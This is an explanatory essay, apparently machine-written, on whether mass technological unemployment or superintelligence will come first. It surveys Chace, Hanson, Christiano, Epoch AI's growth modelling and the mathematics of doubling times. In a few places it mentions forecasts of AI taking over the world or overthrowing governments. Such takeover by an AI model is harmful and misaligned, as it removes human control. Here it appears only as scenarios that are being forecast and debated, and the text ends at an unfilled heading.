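# Whether the economic or the technological singularity comes first, and how progress in AI and human enhancement compounds

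## What the two singularities are and what it means for one to come first

The economic singularity is the point at which most people can no longer earn a living by working, because machines do the work better and more cheaply. The technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work) and of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Both are forecasts, and neither had come true by December 2026. People who expect both disagree about which will come first. If the economic singularity does, human governments and institutions will have to find most people a new source of income, perhaps with decades to do it. If superintelligence comes first, the loss of jobs may be one of the smaller changes.

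### Where the terms come from

The idea of a technological singularity is the older of the two. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage and warns against confusing Good's thesis with a general speed-up of the economy, which people had also begun to call a singularity.

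*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" more exactly, as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement, the process behind it, is a much wider category. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes every case of AI helping to build better AI, even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result.

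The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) traces its technological sense to 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularized the term and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

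The idea of an economic singularity came later. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, argued that before the technological singularity, automation would probably leave most people unemployable and capitalism in need of a replacement. Chace (2016), in *The Economic Singularity*, explained that this would happen because machines will do anything people do for money "cheaper, faster and better". dw2blog's *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024) credits Chace with coining the term, which is right for this sense of it.

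Economists use "economic singularity" to mean something else. Nordhaus's paper, dated two days before Chace's first post, uses it for a boundary beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write of "singularities" that might involve unbounded machine intelligence, unbounded growth or both. "Growth explosion" is a clearer name for the economists' event. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, follow a common convention and define it as growth in world output of 30% a year or more. That definition doesn't involve jobs, so a growth explosion could in principle happen while most people still work for a living. Most people could also lose their livelihoods without a growth explosion.

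### Doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. An economy growing at 2% a year, a little below the world's growth rate since the Industrial Revolution, doubles in 35 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in about two years and eight months. A growth explosion can therefore simply be exponential growth with a very short doubling time.

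In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time itself shrinks. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and that they run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The intervals add up to four years:

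2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

With a constant doubling time of two years, speed would rise fourfold in four years and about a thousandfold in twenty. With the shrinking intervals, speed reaches a thousand times its starting value roughly a day and a half before the end of year four. In the model, it becomes infinite at the four-year mark, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone working on such models takes the infinity literally, since some limit will stop the real process earlier. In Solomonoff's example, faster chips have needed ever more labour and capital, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however fast its designers think. The model could still describe the years before the limit is reached, but such curves can fail badly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors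 fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has passed with the population still finite.

When growth is accelerating, "doubling time" can mean the time a doubling would take if today's rate held steady, or the time the next doubling will actually take, which is shorter. Li and colleagues work through an example with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If this is the steady-rate figure, the next doubling takes 3.94 months and their model reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If it is the actual length of the next doubling, the model reaches infinity after 19 months. These numbers are illustrations and not forecasts, but published doubling times for AI progress can be ambiguous in the same way.

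### The milestones in dispute

Much of the argument about which singularity comes first is really about five separate milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | AI good enough that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert AI | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could do all white-collar work |
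| Superintelligence | AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual work |
| Most people unemployable | The economic singularity: most people can no longer earn a living by working |
| Growth explosion | World output grows by 30% a year or more |

The definitions of the automated AI researcher and top-expert AI follow *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calls them the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. "Far surpasses" is vague. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives one way to define it: the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Other thresholds would be just as defensible, and the choice can change a forecast date substantially. *AI Futures Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for human-level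 AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

Automated AI researchers, top-expert AI and superintelligence are defined by what machines can do, so a company could reach any of them in a data centre while the outside world looked much as before. Unemployability and a growth explosion are changes in the economy, and they depend on what people build, buy, permit and prefer. The technological singularity requires both superintelligence and very fast change in the world. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without a technological singularity in the strict sense.

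### Automatable and automated

Work is automatable when machines could do it at no greater cost than people, and automated when machines do it. Suppose a machine can do a clerk's job for $60,000 a year and the clerk earns $50,000. The job is not yet automatable, because the machine costs more than the clerk. It becomes automatable when the machine's cost falls to $50,000 or the clerk's pay rises to $60,000. It becomes automated only when employers install the machines, which may take years longer.

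In one model described in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, rising wages lead to full automation without any improvement in robots. Robots capable of all human work can already be built at a fixed price, but at first nobody builds them because ordinary equipment is a better investment. As the economy grows, wages rise until a robot pays for itself, and firms then build robots in quantity.

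Forecasts often predict when AI will be able to do something rather than when people will use it to do so. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when various milestones would become feasible for AI. We can't infer from these answers when most people will notice a difference at work.

Automating work does not necessarily leave people unable to earn a living. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise with output even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while labour's share drops from 60% to 3%. Total wages would then be five times what they were, and there would be a growth explosion without an economic singularity. Wages can also fall, for instance if robots become so productive that investors move capital out of the equipment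 human workers use and into more robots. Labour's share of income is therefore a poor guide to whether workers can live on their pay.

### What logic fixes about the order

Some orderings are impossible by definition. A superintelligence is also a top-expert AI, so superintelligence cannot come before top-expert AI. AI research is expert work, so a top-expert AI is also an automated AI researcher, unless AI research is one of the few exceptions that "virtually all tasks" allows or the system costs too much to run. An AI that can do every job can do AI research, so the moment when all work becomes automatable cannot come before the automated AI researcher.

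The economic singularity, unlike the technological one, need not wait for the automated AI researcher, because it requires only that most people lose their livelihoods, and very few people are AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier companies employ thousands of them. Machines that could drive, clean, cook, keep accounts and answer telephones could make most people unemployable even if they were very bad at research.

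Fast growth could also come early. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Robots could run mines and factories without being able to invent anything. Mass unemployment could also occur without fast growth if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. This might not last, because once machines can do all the work of production, growth stays slow only if they are slow or expensive to build, or if some scarce resource limits output.

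The definitions also allow the opposite sequence, in which AI research is among the first kinds of work to be automated. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than they know anyone else's. An automated AI researcher could then exist while lawyers, nurses and plumbers were still working.

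Anyone who expects superintelligence must expect machines to be capable of all white-collar work by then at the latest. If "the economic singularity" meant only that machines could do most office jobs, it would come first or at the same time almost by definition. The real dispute is about whether people will actually have lost their livelihoods by then. That depends on how long AI takes to get from automating its own research to superintelligence, and how long employers take to replace people once machines can do the work. If the first takes months and the second takes a decade, superintelligence comes first, even though machines could do the office work earlier. If self-improvement fades, employers have plenty of time to replace people first.

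### The rival views

Chace holds that machines well short of superintelligence will take most paid work, and that the economic singularity will come well before the technological one. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, treats the singularity as an economy-wide event in which machine intelligence at about the human level sets off growth far above any past trend. A third view, closest to that of Lifland and colleagues, is that AI companies automate their own research first, and superintelligence follows before AI has taken over most other work. Others expect neither singularity to be sudden, and they can point to simulations by Almeida and colleagues that produce a growth explosion only under specific and perhaps unlikely assumptions. A fifth view starts from the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed in 1993. Some of these enhance people,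 through closer links with computers or improvements to human biology, so humans would become more capable as machines do.

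## The view that jobs disappear before superintelligence arrives

Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, has argued since 2015 that machines will take almost all paid work before any of them is superintelligent. To take someone's job, a machine only has to do the work the employer pays for at a lower cost. Superintelligence would require more because, as Chace (2025) wrote in *Forbes*, "there is more to life than jobs."

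In his first post on the subject, Chace predicted that automation would eliminate jobs within three decades, by about 2045, and "well before" the technological singularity. In 2016 he added that machines already recognised faces better than people did, were catching up in speech and were improving quickly at language. Most workers in rich countries are in service industries, and Chace thought their jobs depended on these abilities. He also found it hard to see how people would still be doing most manual jobs in factories and warehouses "a couple of decades from now" (the mid-2030s). He thought the public would probably notice the threat to jobs when drivers lost theirs, and on the web page for his book he calls self-driving cars the likely "canary in the coal mine".

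### Why Chace thinks a basic income is not enough

Many people who accept the forecast think a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, would solve the problem. Chace expects even Americans to accept such payments once most of them plainly can't get work. In 2015 he worried about a society in which most people lived on state payments while a minority, perhaps a small one, owned most of the wealth and carried out all remaining economic activity. He thought the technologies he expected would put that minority under "immense temptation" to separate itself from everyone else cognitively and physically as well as economically. He called the two classes "the gods and the useless", terms he took from the historian Yuval Harari. He did not claim to know what should replace capitalism.

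He has since added practical objections. People's needs differ, so equal payments would suit few of them, and a merely basic income would be a poor share of an enormously rich economy. *The Economic Singularity Discussion Paper and Questions*, which appeared on his website in mid-2026, points to the Covid pandemic, when governments spent trillions of dollars supporting people who could not work, which they could not have kept doing for much longer. Chace thinks a generous income for everyone becomes affordable once machines have made most goods and services very cheap. But people would need the money as soon as they lost their jobs, and prices might take years to fall.

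Chace seems to have become less afraid of the owners. In 2025 he argued that if oligarchs retreated to fortified islands and let everyone else starve, their machines would be useless because they would have no customers left. Hanson had already objected to a similar claim in a review of Chace's book. He wrote that an economy can do well if average demand is high and growing, even while median demand falls. Rich owners could keep trading with one another. If that is right, Chace can't count on the owners' self-interest, and redistribution would depend on governments being strong enough to tax them.

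### The Luddite fallacy

Most economists in 2016 would have called Chace's forecast the Luddite fallacy, after the English workers who smashed machines in the early industrial revolution. When a machine makes a product cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, and people find work supplying those. Economists call the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labour fallacy. Chace agrees with them that automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment in the past.

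He replied in 2016 that the economy invents fewer new kinds of job than people suppose. He cited an unnamed analysis of US labour statistics, which found that 80% of today's job categories already existed in 1900 and that 90% of Americans work in jobs that existed then. This is weak evidence, because the result depends on how finely jobs are sorted. Lorry driving, for example, is an old job if it counts as "carrying goods" but a new one if it counts as "driving motor vehicles". Even if the figures are right, they partly undermine his argument, since they would mean that most Americans do jobs that more than a century of automation has failed to remove.

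He now gives a better reply. He grants that demand may be unlimited and that new jobs will keep appearing, but he sees no reason why people should be the ones to do them. He gives the example of horses, about 22 million of which worked in the United States in 1915. The country has about two million horses today, because engines met the growing demand for transport. The lump-of-labour argument shows that work won't run out, but people could still stop being the cheapest way to do any of it.

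Restrepo (2025) models this harder case in *We Won't be Missed*, which describes an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. People may keep some of the less essential work, but their wages converge towards the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Suppose a machine that does a bookkeeper's work costs $40,000 a year to run. A human bookkeeper can still earn up to $40,000. If the cost falls to $400, the bookkeeper can keep the job only by accepting $400 a year, which is too little to live on. Chace's argument therefore depends heavily on machines being cheaper than people. If machines were better at everything but expensive to run, many people could still earn a living.

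People might also keep the jobs that customers want a person to do. In the Future of Life Institute interview *From Peak Horse to Peak Human* in July 2025, Gus Docker suggested to Chace that rich customers might pay for handmade goods or human company. Chace answered that handmade luxuries are prestigious only while few people can have them, and that nobody will pay a stranger for company when all their friends have free time too. He expects a few stars to make money this way, as a few musicians and podcasters do today.

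The argument is far from settled. London Futurists noted in 2026 that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy. But the venture capital firm a16z dismisses talk of a jobs apocalypse as "unhelpful marketing, bad economics, and worse history", as quoted in Future Around & Find Out's notes to another interview with Chace.

### Losing a living while keeping a job

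David Wood, who presents the London Futurists podcast with Chace, focuses more on pay. In *Disbelieve?* (2024), a post on his blog dw2, he expects that over the next few decades more and more people will be unable to find work that pays enough. People will still do some tasks, but these jobs may be few and badly paid. People still wash cars by hand because their labour costs less than the machines that could do it. Uber drivers earn less than taxi drivers used to, when passengers paid extra for a driver who knew the streets. Companies that save money by automating may also spend it on more machines instead of more staff.

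Wood suggests that rising inequality may be an early stage of the economic singularity, though he doesn't think the full event is inevitable. The inequality is doubtful evidence, since it has other possible causes and Wood only partly blames automation. But his emphasis on pay helps the case that jobs will go first, because if low pay is enough to bring about the economic singularity, it could happen before machines can do every job.

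Vinge connected unemployment with the technological singularity in his 1993 essay. He expected automation to replace people in higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. Predictions of technological unemployment would then finally come true. He treated this as a symptom of the singularity, whereas Chace forecasts two separate events with a gap between them.

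### Whether narrow machines come first

A long gap between the loss of jobs and superintelligence requires narrow AI systems to spread through the economy before a general system arrives. Chace's early posts describe machines with separate talents, such as recognising faces, understanding speech or driving. Systems like these could take over one trade after another while superintelligence was still far off. But if a general system comes first, the machine that takes the office jobs may be only a few improvements away from superintelligence. Chace did not state this assumption in 2015 or 2016, but "well before" is hard to justify without it.

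General language models came into wide use while self-driving cars were still rare and robots had not yet taken over most manual work. In January 2025, on London Futurists' *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro*, one of the hosts admitted having expected self-driving cars to spread quickly and alert everyone to technological unemployment, but said, "It's actually done neither of those things." Six months later, Chace named three American cities where the cars were on the road and estimated that they were in about a dozen Chinese cities.

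Shapiro, a writer on automation, attributed the delay to the time voters, regulators and managers take to approve a new technology. He estimated that full adoption usually takes one or two decades. Chace thinks competition will overcome their resistance, because a country that protects its human drivers or lawyers will find those services too expensive. Both could be right, because a ban could delay adoption for years before competition ends it.

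AI's largest effects have also turned up in places that Chace's 2016 post did not emphasise. The post singled out factory and warehouse workers and did not mention mathematicians. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, gives coding and mathematics as examples of fields that AI may transform while leaving others largely unaffected. He thinks this outcome looks a little more plausible at present than superintelligent agents taking over the economy, though he adds that no one can tell for sure.

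Robots will probably keep spreading more slowly than software. A company can offer a new language model to thousands of offices on the day it is finished, but every robot has to be built, delivered and maintained. This is awkward for Chace, who now expects mass unemployment to come only when machines can do the last jobs left to people. In his *Forbes* article he argued that, because demand is elastic, there will be jobs for almost everyone as long as people can do some things that machines can't. He therefore rejected the idea that unemployment will rise gradually as one profession after another is automated, and called the eventual collapse an "avalanche". In the interview he gave a cartoon version in which everyone ends up as a plumber until machines are better at plumbing.

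On that account, the economic singularity cannot happen until robots can do work such as plumbing. Superintelligence might come sooner, because it consists of intellectual abilities and doesn't require manual skill. The avalanche argument therefore implies that jobs will disappear later, which makes it more likely that superintelligence will come first. Wood's point about pay suggests how the economic singularity could still come first. If millions of accountants and programmers retrained as plumbers, plumbers' pay might fall below what a person can live on long before robots could do their work.

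### How the dates and the gap have changed

Chace admits that he started poorly as a forecaster, with a 1980 article predicting that machines would take over work within a few years. Hanson argued in his review of *The Economic Singularity* that the book's forecast was premature too. Like Chace, Hanson expects machines to take most jobs eventually, but according to the book, he thinks this will take many decades and probably centuries.

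The book argues from three premises: machines can in principle do the tasks that make up our jobs, they are approaching or passing human ability with images and language, and they are improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all three could have been true for centuries. Computing power could grow exponentially for decades while jobs disappeared at a slow, steady rate, if each tenfold increase brought another 3% of jobs within reach of machines. Chace's dates hold only if the next few improvements bring a large share of jobs within reach, and the three premises don't establish that.

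The two men made a bet on a related question. Chace's book had cited a prediction from May 2015 by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered odds of 50 to 1 against, and Chace accepted. Hanson would pay $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay $100 if they didn't. The terms, as Overcoming Bias records them, required "full human level common sense AI". At those odds the bet was worth taking for anyone who gave the prediction more than about a 2% chance, so accepting it didn't show much confidence that Hinton was right. Hanson won, judging by the discussion paper on Chace's website, which was written at about the time the bet fell due. The paper describes AIs as geniuses in some respects and fools in others, and gives their lack of common sense as the main reason they have not yet taken whole jobs at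 scale.

Chace still expects jobs to go first, but he is much less sure of it than he was in 2015. In the July 2025 interview he said he goes "round in circles" on the question. Sometimes he thinks the AI needed to take every job would have to be so general that superintelligence would arrive at the same time or earlier. On the whole he still put the economic singularity first, with a gap that might be five minutes or ten years. Two months later, in *Forbes*, he expected a gap of "a few years" and called 2040 a very reasonable possibility for the end of jobs. The heads of the leading AI companies had suggested it could happen this decade, which he thought too soon because human inertia slows automation.

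The 2026 discussion paper brings the date forward again, perhaps to the 2030s, and illustrates it with a story set in 2033. Most people in the story earn their living by supervising AI agents, and their job descriptions change more often every year. Then, within days of one another, several companies release AI workers that have as much common sense as an adult, can do any task a person can, and need no supervision. Firms that adopt them dismiss most of their staff, competitors must follow or go bust, and within months people have lost most of the jobs at most companies in the developed world. Some countries ban the new systems, but almost all of them lift the ban within a year. The paper does not explain how the AI workers take over physical work such as plumbing so quickly.

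In this version, a single general system takes the jobs, and Chace no longer lists separate talents. This leaves very little time between the loss of jobs and the arrival of superintelligence. In the 2025 interview, Chace agreed that an AI at human level in everything would already be superintelligent in many respects, and he guessed that common sense might be one of the last abilities to arrive. If employers can't replace people until AI has common sense, most jobs will last until AI is very nearly superintelligent.

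## The view that the whole economy speeds up first

Chace's forecast is about jobs. A related view, about output, is that machines well short of superintelligence will be useful enough to make the world economy grow visibly faster, and that superintelligence will come later. Growth could speed up while people still hold many of the jobs, so this view doesn't depend on which human ability machines acquire last.

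### Christiano's argument from weaker machines

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, made the best-known case for this order in a February 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano argued that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will build it earlier, and that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both premises are true, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest AI appears. In his example, AI that is "merely very powerful" might make the economy grow by 50% a year, though not by 100%. He expected the gap between the two stages to last years rather than months or decades.

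Investors are one reason the whole economy would speed up first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that would transform the world but couldn't take it over. Investors would have funded the earlier AI because six months of enormous profits would have repaid them.

Christiano called this a slow takeoff. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, a test that the forecasting group AI Impacts has used to examine the historical record. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. The world economy currently grows by about 3% a year.

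The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles also belongs to a four-year period in which it at least doubles. It means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose growth in four successive years is 10%, 15%, 22% and 30%. Output has then doubled, so a year of 100% growth could follow without proving Christiano wrong. If the rates are instead 5%, 8%, 15% and 30%, output has risen by only about 70%, and a year of 100% growth would prove him wrong even though the economy had visibly sped up. His test is therefore stricter than the claim that growth accelerates visibly first.

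The pattern has held for most of history. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled over a period four times as long. The only exceptions it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But these exceptions fall around the spread of farming, one of the few past changes comparable to the one Christiano was forecasting.

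Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but chimpanzees have nothing close to human industry. If AI has a similar threshold, machines just below it will be of little use, and the economy won't speed up much until machines cross it. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies will try to make every version of AI as useful as they can.

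Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and in 2021 he pointed to obstacles that can keep useful AI from increasing output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if trials and approval take most of the time. He expected output to stay near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around such obstacles altogether. This is a serious problem for the test, because Christiano's premises are mainly about what weaker AI could do, but measured output depends on what people let it do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also distrusts output as a measure, and argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over the world before economic growth accelerates at all.

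Christiano would be clearly wrong if output doubled in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it. He has also suggested watching the revenue of general AI systems, which on his view should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. There may be little time for either the four-year doubling or that revenue to come first. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Arrival that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling beforehand. This would not settle the test, because a superintelligence might not double world output in its first year, but it would mean that weaker AI had not transformed the economy first.

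### Hanson's history of growth

Robin Hanson reaches a similar order from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering about two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures come from estimates of population, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. He found that the whole history could be described as three eras, or growth modes, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. His later article for IEEE Spectrum gives these rounded figures:

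| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

Each change of era took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson wrote in the article that if another change sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every week to month. His rounded figures give a longer range of about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). The 1998 paper gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, starting from an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, which Hanson thought the economy was still approaching. Even if the economy doubled every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year.

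Hanson argues that only a very broad innovation could have this effect. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one would soon bring diminishing returns. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people (he thought they would most likely be copies of human brains) would raise growth because factories could make them much faster than families can raise and educate workers, and because the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on improving them.

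On Hanson's account, a growth explosion can begin without superintelligence, and it might bring the economic singularity with it. If machines could do every task, he expects wages would fall too low for most people to live on, although anyone who owned a small share of the new wealth could live comfortably.

Hanson explains the suddenness of the change by picturing human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. If many tasks lie at nearly the same height, a small rise floods them all at once. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were copied brains, whose strengths and weaknesses would match our own. Language models have a very different mix of abilities, so this part of the argument applies poorly to them, and they may automate tasks gradually.

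Growth could also speed up only shortly before superintelligence arrives. Hanson calculates that if the next change is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, output will be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold. An economy growing that fast could soon produce a superintelligence. It might even fail Christiano's test, because output would double in the four years before annual doubling began only if it grew by roughly 24% a year for three years after one ordinary year.

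Two past changes of speed are very little evidence for predicting another, and Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version that the history only "weakly suggests" one. He also checked what his preferred model would have predicted from the data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but it dated the industrial mode's takeover to about 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

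Growth since then has also fallen short of the model. In the full model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when the economy grows at the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been nearer 3%. The broad observation that growth has sped up enormously more than once doesn't depend on this curve, but the forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks does.

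Hanson admits that a theory like his is less testable than one in physics. His possible dates for the next change range from 1976 to 2120, so waiting won't soon show whether he is right. But a jump in world growth that came from improving one small sector would contradict his account of the cause. So would a single machine that improved itself unnoticed and took over the world within a week, a scenario he called interesting but unlikely to happen any time soon.

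### How much growth comes from research

The heads of several AI companies expect AI to transform the world mainly by speeding up science. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They argue that research and development contributes less to growth than people suppose, and that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work.

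Erdil and Barnett begin with growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which averaged about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of it came from giving each worker more equipment and other capital. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of these points to research paid for by private firms. Public research is only about a quarter of research spending, but its benefits may spread further. Erdil and Barnett use an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens that public research accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research contribute 0.4 points out of 1.9, or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge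 account for much of the rest of total factor productivity growth.

Erdil and Barnett then compare the gains from automating different kinds of work. In the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. They estimate that 10% more research has about a fifth of that effect. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating ordinary work would therefore create the most value, because the economy spends the most on it.

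These figures could understate research's contribution to growth, since its benefits are hard to trace and often go to firms that didn't pay for it. Erdil and Barnett address this objection by supposing that research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they think unlikely. Using work by Bloom and colleagues, they calculate that even then, extra research would raise output only half as much as an equal percentage of extra labour.

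Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about all of this, we can't infer from it which work AI will automate first. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year. If the leading AI companies employed 5,000 researchers at $1 million each, those researchers would earn $5 billion, or one ten-thousandth of the total. AI could replace all of them before replacing anyone else, and 99.99% of the value of automating labour would still come from other jobs. Research's share of past growth is also a poor guide to what would happen if the amount of research suddenly rose a thousandfold. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

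Their separate argument about the order is that research requires many kinds of skill. They took 14 tasks from an official list of what medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in 12 research occupations and found a similar mixture of reasoning, complex computer use and physical work. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

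This argument is good for medical research but weaker for AI research, which doesn't involve tissue samples. AI researchers also have to manage long projects, use complicated software and work with colleagues, and a machine with those skills could probably do much other office work. But an AI company could use the machine for its own research immediately, while other employers might take years to adopt it.

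A better reply for Erdil and Barnett is that an automated AI researcher might not lead quickly to superintelligence. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. If extra ideas are a poor substitute for extra experiments, progress will slow until chipmakers produce more chips, which requires a large part of the economy to speed up too. Erdil and Barnett note that if labour and capital were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as they are in American manufacturing, the acceleration would stop before software became even ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how hard this substitution is in AI research. Their view of which singularity comes first depends much more on this unknown than on the 20% figure.

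They predict that several waves of automation will displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion about AI before AI causes explosive progress in medicine, technology or the economy. They would be wrong if AI research produced a superintelligence while most people's work was much as it is today. Erdil doesn't rule this out. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

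### Epoch's simulated economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models how automation would affect growth. In the model, the economy spends part of its output on computing power and on research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do more tasks. Copies of the AI then work alongside people, which raises output, so the economy can afford still more computing power.

Potlogea and Ho found that this loop could push growth above 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and that growth passed 30% a year when the share reached between 50% and 70%. This surprised them, because they had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more, just as a shortage of delivery drivers can limit a factory with very fast machines. They then assumed that AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, that investors were unsure how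 much work AI would ever be able to do, and that displaced workers never moved to other tasks. With these constraints, growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, but it passed 30% only around the point where AI could do every task.

These results support Christiano's second premise, because they show how AI far short of superintelligence could have a very large economic effect, but they are not good forecasts. With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the commitment announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. One reason may be that a single planner makes all the model's investment decisions for the good of everyone. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives another reason, which is that the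 model assumes AI can replace human labour in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Some of its other simplifications lower its projections, such as leaving out progress in technologies other than AI.

GATE also can't be used to determine whether fast growth would come before superintelligence, because its assumptions exclude the main rival view. Its tasks differ only in how hard they are for AI, not in whether they are mental or manual, so AI research can't be a special case that companies automate first. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in a note that the model doesn't allow an intelligence explosion driven by software in the usual sense. In the model, AI software could improve a hundredfold or more in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year.

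Some economists expect AI to improve very quickly without much effect on economic growth for years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% more reasonable. If they are right, world output won't double over any four-year period before the late 2030s, and any superintelligence companies build before then will arrive in an economy growing only a little faster than today's.

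## The view that superintelligence comes first, inside AI companies

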